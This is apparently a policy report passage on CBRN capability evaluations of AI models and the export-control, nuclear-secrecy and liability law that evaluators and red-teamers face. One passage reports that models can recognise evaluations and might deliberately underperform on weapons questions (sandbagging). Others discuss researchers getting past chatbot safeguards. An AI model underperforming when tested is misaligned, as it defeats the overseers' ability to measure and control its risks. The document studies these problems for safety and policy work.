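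Because only three chemists took part, replacing one could change the conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in total, and recommends that Anthropic recruit more.

The experts also found serious mistakes, including quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses the model had guessed. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward, so the same transcript could help a trained chemist but mislead a novice.

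Expert ratings alone do not show what an attacker could have done without the model, so evaluators add a comparison group that has only the internet. These comparisons used to be small and rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial at only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. Groups of 8–10 people in that trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

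Gupta and colleagues divided 527 participants into three groups. One planned with an ordinary search engine, and another planned with the model. The third used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded each plan at least four times without knowing whether its author had used the model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and worth at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

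| Weapon type | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear (acquiring and smuggling material) | 26% | No |

In the chemical and radiological rows, the model gave expert-level instruction about equally often, but only the radiological plans were materially better than what people produced with a search engine. Without that comparison, an evaluator would have judged the two risks to be similar. The grades are still estimates, because nobody could ethically carry out the plans to test them.

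### A trial in a real laboratory

Evaluators can test practical skill by replacing the weapon with something harmless. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

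Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance. On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

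So the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

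The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Newer models might help more, and users may have become better at asking for help. High scores on virology tests are not enough to show that newer models help more, because the 2025 models also scored well and helped novices only modestly in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

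### The decision about release

Companies compare the results with thresholds they wrote themselves. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but treated it as though it had. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, mainly because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company then released the model, with biological safeguards on the public version.

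Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, which its *System Card* (2026) treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as the public version of Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators including Frontier Design and METR tested the model before release.

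The same finding does not always lead to the same safeguards. They can depend as much on a company's judgement of how far a model exceeds a threshold as on the threshold itself. In July, Anthropic had also placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and given it the protections it already used for an older model, Opus 4.8.

After a radiological test found uplift, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the weakness and updated its content filter. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, according to Gupta and colleagues. Amazon could not have targeted the weakness this precisely without first seeing where the model's answers helped.

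### Why evaluators remove refusals

A model that knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions but refuses to answer 90 of the 100 can score at most 10, and an evaluator who took that score at face value would conclude that the model knew almost nothing. Refusals similarly lowered Mythos 5.1's performance in expert testing, uplift trials and the automated tests for CB-1, so Anthropic took several of the published scores from an earlier helpful-only version, which still refused occasionally.

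The public will never use the helpful-only version, so its score exaggerates the risk as long as the safeguards work. But a user may find a way around a filter, and a thief who copies the model can retrain it to stop refusing. Companies also deliberately relax some safeguards for vetted customers. Anthropic's system card of June 2026, *Claude Fable 5*, concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, even though the company judged it to be below CB-2. Tests of the public version alone would probably have missed this.

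Evaluators need to test both the helpful-only version of a model, to learn how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the public version, to learn how hard it is to make them fail.

Limits on a model's resources, like refusals, can make a test understate what the model can do. In one of the CB-2 tests, people and models design RNA sequences, a task that requires advanced skill but no weapon. The people could take two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of access to tools and a limit on how much text it could process. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources and suggests that a larger allowance might have raised the model's score. Full elicitation therefore takes money and computing time, and companies in a hurry to release a model may be tempted to save on both.

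A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and might then hold back on a weapons question that it would answer for a customer. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell evaluations from real use, even when it did not say so. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance and refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, thezvi also reports. Underperformance would be harder to detect in a transcript if the model did not write down its reasons or mention that it had recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

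Realistic test questions are harder for a model to identify as tests, but they also elicit more dangerous answers. If a question looks exactly like an attacker's, with a real agent and a plausible plan, the answer is more useful to anyone who steals it.

### What an evaluation leaves behind

An evaluation produces files that can outlast the test. No standard ranking of them by hazard appears in the published evaluations, but a reasonable order, from most to least dangerous, would be:

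1. **Helpful-only models.** Someone who stole one could ask it new questions indefinitely, including questions the evaluators never thought of.
2. **Grading keys and expert corrections.** Specialists have checked these, so they contain fewer errors than the model's own answers.
3. **Transcripts and finished attack plans.** They may contain detailed instructions, but a thief would not know which parts were wrong.
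4. **Prompts.** A list of good questions shows which steps specialists consider difficult, but it does not solve them.
5. **Scores and general rubrics.** Companies publish many of these, and they reveal little beyond which tasks a model does well.

Which files are most dangerous depends on the test. The answer key to a quiz on routine laboratory methods is much less dangerous than a transcript about producing an agent. Files can also become more dangerous in combination. Gupta and colleagues' study produced 353 attack plans written or revised with the model, and experts graded the steps of each one. A thief who stole a plan and its grades together would learn which steps need more work. Evaluators could easily reduce this risk by keeping the plans and grades in separate systems and deleting the plans once nobody needs to check the results.

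### How much hazardous output is needed

Evaluators can avoid some hazardous output by using a proxy task, a harmless task that requires the same skills as a hazardous one. They can also leave the most sensitive questions to governments.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Hazardous output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | That a low-scoring model lacks important knowledge | Whether a person could use the knowledge | Little or none |
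| Proxy task | Whether the model helps with the same skills in harmless work | Whether the help carries over to a weapon | Little or none |
| Elicitation with expert grading | Whether hazardous answers look correct and complete | Whether the plan would work, and what the model adds if there is no comparison group | Substantial |
| Classified government testing | Whether answers match secret facts about real weapons | Whether outsiders would agree with the finding | Substantial, inside secure facilities |

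Proxy tasks can be quite informative. For Mythos 5.1, Frontier Design ran an exercise in which five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. The two teams that included plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the general microbiologists. This suggests that AI can replace some scarce expertise, which is the central concern of CB-2. The exercise produced this evidence without asking anyone to plan an attack. However, the specialists noticed technical problems that the model missed, and an attacker might face different problems than a defender would.

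A test that looks hazardous can be less informative than a harmless one. Anthropic has also tested whether models can design DNA fragments that evade order screening and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. The company plans to drop this test because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. Such tests create sensitive material without giving good evidence of danger, so evaluators should have to explain what decision a hazardous answer would inform.

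Classified testing is most useful for nuclear weapons, where a company often cannot know whether an answer is right. The US nuclear weapons agency, for example, could compare Claude's answers with information that Anthropic was not allowed to see. But outsiders have to trust the agency's judgement, and independent researchers cannot repeat the test.

Evaluators could start with harmless tests and move to hazardous ones only when the results don't settle an important decision. A model that failed the virology tests would need little further testing for biological weapons risk. This approach once spared evaluators much hazardous work, but leading models now pass these tests easily.

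Some companies can still stop testing early. If a company already treats a model as CB-1 and applies the corresponding safeguards, eliciting more weapon instructions from it may not change anything. Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials for models that are no more capable than their predecessors, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

Testing a safeguard also requires a less complete answer than testing a capability. An independent researcher who wants to show that a chatbot's filter fails can usually stop once the model begins to give a prohibited answer. The researcher may not know whether the answer is correct, but the company can check that privately. Eliciting complete instructions would add little evidence about the filter and would leave the researcher with a more dangerous file and possibly greater legal risk.

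Full elicitation is hardest to replace when a company must judge whether a new model has crossed a higher threshold, or what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. Specialists then need to see the model's best answers, but not always a whole plan. Experts can grade production and release separately, so no single file contains both. However, a plan can fail because its steps do not fit together, and someone has to read the whole plan to find that out.

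## The legal risks evaluators face today

In the United States, whether a specialist may read a model's answers about weapons can depend on the specialist's nationality. Export controls restrict who may receive certain technical information, and they can apply even if the information never leaves the country. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many of the world's leading biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or EU citizens. If a company hires them to grade its tests in California, showing them information about biological weapons may count as an export.

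The main weapons statutes protect honest evaluators because liability under them depends on purpose. But civil liability for export violations is strict, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, so a company can be penalised for an accidental violation. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### How a domestic test becomes an export

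The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and information with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. The regulations call the information they control "technology", and it includes unpublished methods for producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes and the "technical data" needed to make them.

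Both definitions depend on what the information is for, so an AI model's answer can qualify as easily as an engineer's drawing. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several types of military equipment. The institute worked with an expert who used to make such assessments for the State Department, and judged that every model had produced probable ITAR technical data in at least one category. It has not disclosed the categories, and nobody tested the answers by building anything from them. The test is therefore good evidence that models can produce controlled information, but weak evidence about biological weapons in particular.

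Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency to identify that country, while the ITAR include every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

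Neither the EAR nor the ITAR covers information that is already public. The EAR exclude material that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. They also exclude fundamental research, which *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* describes as non-commercial research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The ITAR exclusion is narrower and depends on the information being available through particular channels, such as bookshops and public libraries. Textbook material is therefore not controlled when a model reproduces it. But confidential test results generally don't qualify for the exclusions, and a model may combine public facts from different sources into instructions that nobody has published.

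The EAR exclusion for published information can reward the wrong behaviour. A researcher might need a licence to show a toxin protocol privately to a vetted foreign colleague, but might escape the licensing rules by posting the same protocol on an open website.

The EAR's rule against Americans assisting weapons work applies wherever they are, so an American evaluator could not avoid it by running the test in London. Commerce widened the rule in March 2021 by specifying what counts as support, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. The rule depends on what the person knows, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that "knowledge" in the EAR includes both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. Even so, the rule should not cover a good-faith evaluation, for the reasons given earlier.

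### A British reader in San Francisco

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco employs a British microbiologist. An American colleague elicits instructions from an unreleased model and sends her the transcript to grade.

The company first has to check her immigration status. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the EAR rule does not apply to US citizens, green card holders, or people with protected status such as asylum. If she is on a work visa, the rule applies, and the company has to work out what the transcript contains.

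| What the transcript contains | Rules that apply | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| A method that is already public | Neither, if it meets the exclusions | Nothing |
| An unpublished method for producing ricin | EAR | Probably no licence, because Britain belongs to the Australia Group |
| A method for turning anthrax into a military weapon | ITAR | State Department authorisation |

The Australia Group is a set of countries, including most Western allies, that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the EAR let companies share certain biological technologies with nationals of these countries without a licence. If the microbiologist were Brazilian, the company would probably need a licence, because Brazil is not a member. If she worked for a British government agency on a joint biodefence programme, an EAR exception for cooperating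 governments might apply instead.

The ITAR are less flexible. They have an exemption for some exports to Britain, Canada and Australia, but it doesn't cover controlled information about biological agents. If the microbiologist had been a Chinese citizen before becoming British, the EAR would treat the transcript as an export to Britain alone, while the ITAR would treat it as an export to China as well. The State Department normally refuses to license military exports to China.

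A first authorisation from either department can take a month or more, while companies try to finish evaluations within weeks. If the company planned to release the model in three weeks, the microbiologist might not be able to read the anthrax transcript in time. However, both departments can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a large company could apply long before it had a model to test. The delay is therefore less serious for its permanent staff than for an outside specialist it needs at short notice.

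The company may also struggle to sort its transcripts. Just Security estimates that deciding whether information is controlled typically takes hours of expert work. At two hours each, 500 transcripts would take one person about six months. A company can reduce the risk with a technology control plan, which universities and defence firms already use and which includes precautions such as staff screening and logs of who saw what. It could have American staff check each transcript before foreign staff see it. That would not help if the microbiologist questioned the model herself, because she would see the answer before anyone could check it.

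### OpenAI's request and the government's response

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House to remove "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" (Lehane, 2025). He wanted the Commerce and State departments to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports related to CBRN safety work, or to confirm that companies did not need them. Companies could then use vetted foreign staff without applying for individual licences. He also asked for immunity for child-safety testers, but for CBRN work he asked only about export licences. This suggests that OpenAI considered licensing a more immediate problem than prosecution under the weapons statutes. He gave no example of a CBRN test that the rules had delayed.

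Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists BIS's main actions up to June 2026, and none is an authorisation or guidance for CBRN evaluations. It also reports that BIS's licensing slowed on average, so a month may now be an optimistic estimate for getting a licence. Some relief may exist, because the law firm's review does not cover the State Department and would probably not include a private authorisation for one company.

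On June 12, 2026, Commerce told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not exclude only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

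For two weeks, a British evaluator at Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to ask Mythos 5 even a harmless question. The ordinary deemed-export rule applies when someone releases controlled information, but Commerce treated access to the model as an export in itself.

The government was worried about cyberattacks, not CBRN weapons. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) traces the controls to Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards. The government had good reason to act quickly on a serious weakness. But if reporting a weakness can lead to a worldwide shutdown, AI companies have less reason to invite outsiders to look for weaknesses.

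Commerce's legal theory is also open to challenge. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests BIS may not have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce has since withdrawn the controls, so a court may never decide the question.

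The US Commerce Department could again issue a rule on exports of model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds. The Biden administration issued one in January 2025 for the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the underlying export statute remained in force.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

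Information about nuclear weapons can be secret even if the government had no part in creating it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified. Lawyers describe Restricted Data as "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it is secret without an official having to classify it.

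If a model worked out a correct, still-secret design detail from public physics, its answer might be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared. The evaluator might have no way to know this, and officials who do know are generally not allowed to confirm it. This is another reason to leave such questions to classified government testing.

The Act's most serious offences still depend on a person's state of mind. Someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country can receive a life sentence. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe the data would be used that way. An evaluator who shows an answer to an American colleague is unlikely to meet either test, but one who emails it to a foreign laboratory is at greater risk. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure, even if it charges no one.

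The courts have barely tested how far the Atomic Energy Act reaches. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from printing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no access to classified files and said he had used public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to treat privately created information as secret, and no court appears to have considered the question for an AI model's answer.

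### Researchers outside the companies

Independent researchers face the same export and nuclear rules without a compliance department. An American who emails a controlled transcript to a co-author in Switzerland is the exporter. According to Just Security's analysis, if a researcher in London elicits the same information from an American chatbot, the AI company is probably the exporter, and it could still be liable even if the researcher tricked the model. The company therefore has a legal reason to close the researcher's account, even if the work is honest.

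AI companies may also close evaluators' accounts or take legal action against them for breaking the companies' terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited methods that safety researchers commonly use, including ways around safeguards. A researcher who loses an account may also lose access for unrelated work. Some companies have since offered researchers limited protection.

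A company could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who took a bribe to search a database had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher with an ordinary account who asks a chatbot cleverly worded questions can make a similar argument. The argument is weaker for someone who opens a new account under another name after a ban. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy against charging good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

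Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, add that researchers may face liability under a copyright law that restricts breaking digital locks. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made that argument in a commercial dispute, but it might alarm researchers who lack a newspaper's legal resources.

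### How far the law deters testing

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers. In the one case they named, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. None of the cases they describe involves CBRN testing. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

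Their evidence that other researchers hold back comes from informal conversations with colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were too worried to start. It also consists largely of people who want stronger legal protection, so the evidence could understate or overstate how often researchers hold back. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection in March 2024, which shows that the concern was widespread but doesn't show how many tests that concern prevented.

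The effect of legal risk is easier to see in the tests people choose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study whether AI can help with weapons risk inadvertently breaking national security laws or weapons treaties. Because of this risk, and because some findings are dangerous to share, they often use proxy tasks, such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria. Longpre and colleagues describe a similar shift towards Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and test without risking the loss of an account. Either choice can produce good research, but a test of Llama does not show whether a more capable chatbot's safeguards work.

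No prosecution of a good-faith CBRN evaluator appears to be on public record. This is fairly good evidence that prosecutors have not made evaluators a priority, but weaker evidence that the tests are lawful, because companies keep transcripts confidential and outsiders would rarely notice a deemed export. Some companies may also have avoided violations by using only American staff, which excludes some of the best experts.

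BIS has focused its enforcement on computer chips and high-performance computing, but its cases show that legal mistakes can be expensive. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports. BIS said the company's compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test. The bureau has requested enough money to more than double its enforcement team in 2027. An evaluator would face much smaller penalties than a chip exporter, because the maximum partly depends on the value of the transaction, but the statute still allows civil fines of $300,000 or more per violation. If three foreign employees each read 20 controlled transcripts without a licence, the government could in principle count 60 violations and seek at least $18 million.

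Legal liability can also encourage testing. If a public chatbot gave an unpublished ricin method to a user in a country to which such an export required a licence, the developer could be responsible for an illegal export. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this risk should make companies evaluate their models more carefully, if they can do so lawfully. A company that chose not to test would still face strict civil liability for what its chatbot disclosed. An exemption for sharing test results with vetted foreign experts would preserve this incentive, but an exemption that also covered what the released model disclosed to the public would remove it.

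## Existing protections for testers who produce forbidden material or probe systems

A developer who tests whether its image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if the generator does so. A security researcher who breaks into a company's server to show that it is insecure risks a hacking charge. Britain plans to authorise image testers in advance, while the US Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge security researchers who acted in good faith. CBRN evaluation partly resembles both activities, so a legislature could not simply copy either approach.

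### Authorised testing in Britain

British law makes it illegal to create or possess AI-generated images of child abuse. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, telling the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers therefore faced "significant legal jeopardy". The government had just proposed a remedy in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), under which ministers would designate AI developers as authorised testers, along with charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed.

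The proposal became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences. The defence can cover anything a tester does "in the course of, or in connection with" checking whether a technology can create prohibited material. That wording probably covers grading and storing the images as well as asking for them. The regulations can also set conditions and fees, and let the minister suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

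The Act leaves it to the regulations and the conditions on each authorisation to set how many images a tester may make, who may see them and when the tester must destroy them. The government promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and to support the researchers who have to look at the images. The section is in force, but ministers do not appear to have made any regulations yet, so it probably does not protect any testers.

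The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) gives three reasons for this arrangement: the conditions will be technical, AI changes quickly, and officials may need to approve a new tester without waiting for legislation. Parliament must approve the regulations but not the individual authorisations. The memorandum also notes that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions, and the regulations can make a breach a crime punishable by a fine. The Act leaves open whether the tester would also lose the defence. If so, a company that kept its test images a week too long could be prosecuted for possessing them, with a possible prison sentence.

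Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government had widened the defence beyond images to cover other material, such as advice on grooming children. The listed offences include possession of a "paedophile manual", a document with advice on how to abuse children. This is the closest British parallel to a CBRN evaluation, because the forbidden material is a set of instructions that a chatbot can write.

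Ministers can change the list of offences by regulation, with Parliament's approval. Read literally, this power might let them add a weapons offence, but the section's heading refers to obscenity offences, and the memorandum justifies the power as a way to keep up with the law on prohibited images. A minister who used it to add an offence covering nerve agents would therefore invite a legal challenge.

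The same Act handles one related offence differently, by providing a defence that requires no authorisation. The offence, which is not yet in force, is making or possessing an AI model adapted to generate abuse images, and it carries a maximum sentence of five years. Anyone accused of it can avoid conviction by proving that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A researcher who downloaded such a model to study it could use this defence.

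### American exemptions and proposals

In April 2025 the governor of Arkansas signed Act 977, which bans possession of computer-generated abuse images that look like those of a real child. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences* (2025) describes an exemption for material that people view during good-faith AI safety evaluations. The Arkansas Legislature's text of the bill defines "adversarial testing" to include red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

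The Arkansas exemption covers evaluations by an "interactive computer service", a term that American law generally uses for online platforms and internet providers. An AI company testing its own chatbot probably qualifies, but an independent researcher probably does not. The exemption appears to require good faith from the company, not an official's permission, so the company can start testing immediately but may not find out whether its test qualified unless a prosecutor objects.

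The Cicero Institute's *Model State AI Innovation and Child Protection Act*, a think tank's draft for state legislatures to adopt, exempts educational and research institutions that conduct bona fide research "with appropriate safeguards and oversight", but only from the crimes of developing or distributing applications designed to produce abuse material or promote self-harm. The draft also makes it a crime to generate or possess AI-made abuse images, with no exception for research, so a university could lawfully build an abuse-image generator for a study but could not lawfully generate an image with it.

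The exemption also covers the offence for which researchers need it least. Building such an application is a crime only if the developer intends or knows that people will use it to create or spread abuse material, and a university that kept the application in a locked laboratory would lack that intent. The draft does not identify who decides whether safeguards are appropriate and has no rule on destroying the results. If a legislature copied this wording into a CBRN law, a prosecutor and a researcher could reasonably disagree about almost every part of it.

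State exemptions cannot protect anyone from federal charges. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that no federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether models can produce this material. In October 2025, OpenAI sought such protection by requesting immunity for child-safety testers. Developers can still test indirectly, for example by checking separately whether a model will depict children and whether it will produce adult pornography, much as CBRN evaluators use proxy tasks. A model that does both could probably combine them, but the test would not show whether a filter would block the result.

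Two bills in Congress address related problems. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* would use a voluntary framework and limited protection from liability to encourage companies to remove abuse images from the data they use to train models (Congress.wiki, 2025). The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* would protect cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they hold abuse material for law enforcement agencies, provided they meet security requirements and have a contract with the agency (BillTrack50, 2025). The second bill moved from the Senate to the House in May 2026.

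Neither bill would let a developer find out what its model can generate. The storage bill is a useful precedent for the contractor with the nerve-agent detector, because it combines a government contract with security conditions. However, it protects a company that stores material investigators already have, whereas a contractor that elicited hazardous output from a model would be producing new material.

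### Good-faith security research

The Justice Department's 2022 policy is not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, design the work to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that type of system or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it does not qualify.

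Researchers do not have to apply to anyone beforehand, so they can test a flaw as soon as they notice it. But the protection is fairly weak. A later administration could withdraw the policy, and it gives researchers no right they can enforce in court. It also covers only one statute, so federal prosecutors could follow it and still charge the same person under weapons or export law.

The policy also does not clearly cover AI testing. A researcher who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a poison has not broken into anyone's files, and the software may be working as its engineers built it. A prosecutor could reasonably treat the failed safeguard as a security flaw, but the Justice Department wrote the policy before chatbots like these were in wide use.

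Supporters of AI research also sought an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the copyright rule on digital locks, for work on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant such exemptions every three years, refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201; companies can close accounts without relying on copyright law.

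This reasoning is mildly encouraging for people who test a chatbot only by asking it questions, because it suggests that copyright law was never their main obstacle. But the decision did not establish that bypassing a chatbot's safeguards is lawful, and it left researchers' accounts as vulnerable as before.

Earlier in 2024, Longpre and colleagues had asked AI companies to protect researchers who worked in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue these researchers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts. Because a company cannot always tell honest users from dishonest ones, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

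The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that drew on their work, urged Congress to create bounties for people who find flaws in AI systems and suggested a kind of help-line for reporting them. A public reporting channel would help a researcher who had obtained a hazardous output and did not want to depend on the company whose safeguard had failed.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other businesses, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research on its systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. It also waives terms of use that would otherwise forbid the work, and promises to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim.

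Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. Suppose a bank adopts HackerOne's framework for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. A researcher who gets the chatbot to give weapons instructions is protected from action by the bank, but the model's developer has made no such promise and can still ban the researcher.

The owner of a computer can authorise access that would otherwise be a crime under hacking law. But a company's consent does not exempt testers from weapons and export laws, because those laws protect the public and a company cannot consent on the public's behalf.

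### How CBRN evaluation compares

| Question | Child abuse imagery | Security flaw | Hazardous CBRN output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it harm people by existing? | Yes, especially if it shows a real child | No | No, the harm comes from its use |
| Can anyone undo a leak? | No | Usually, by repairing the software | No, though the company may be able to repair the safeguard |
| Does the law ban the activity whatever its purpose? | Largely | It bans unauthorised access, but prosecutors consider purpose | Mostly not, under the main US weapons statutes |

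An AI-generated abuse image can harm a child even if it never leaves the laboratory. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage linking to AI models built around the likenesses of 128 named victims. A test image from such a model would be another abuse image of a real person, so a legislature has good reason to limit how many images testers make. On this point, CBRN evaluators who can keep their files secure have a better claim than image testers to be free of such limits, because instructions for a nerve agent hurt nobody while they stay in a secure file.

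Leaks weaken that claim. If a security researcher's notes leak, the company can repair the flaw, and the notes lose most of their value. An AI company can do much the same if someone publishes a way past its filter, although it cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But no repair would stop a correct recipe for a poison from working. Governments can develop an antidote or a vaccine, which may take years. A leaked recipe could also kill many people, while a leaked software flaw more often leads to financial loss or exposes private information.

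The security precedent therefore supports a broad exemption, with no prior permission required, for people who look for ways past a model's safeguards and stop once they have shown that one works. A company can usually act on what they report. The child abuse precedent supports prior authorisation for evaluators who elicit complete and accurate weapons instructions. An official can then check their security before the dangerous file exists, the only time the check can prevent a leak.

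Existing law makes the case for authorisation weaker for CBRN evaluators than for image testers. Britain needed a special defence because image testers were breaking the law, or coming close to it, by doing their work. The main weapons statutes do not forbid honest CBRN tests, although export and nuclear rules still restrict who may see the results. A compulsory authorisation scheme could therefore require evaluators to get permission for work they are already allowed to do. If a state banned CBRN outputs regardless of purpose, evaluators would be in much the same position as image testers, and the British approach would suit them better.

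Image testers in Britain lost little while they waited for regulations, because their work was already legally risky. But if a legislature banned CBRN outputs and left authorisation to later regulations, AI companies might have to stop evaluations that are lawful today, and they might release new models before an official was ready to authorise testing.

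## Arguments for and against exempting elicitation

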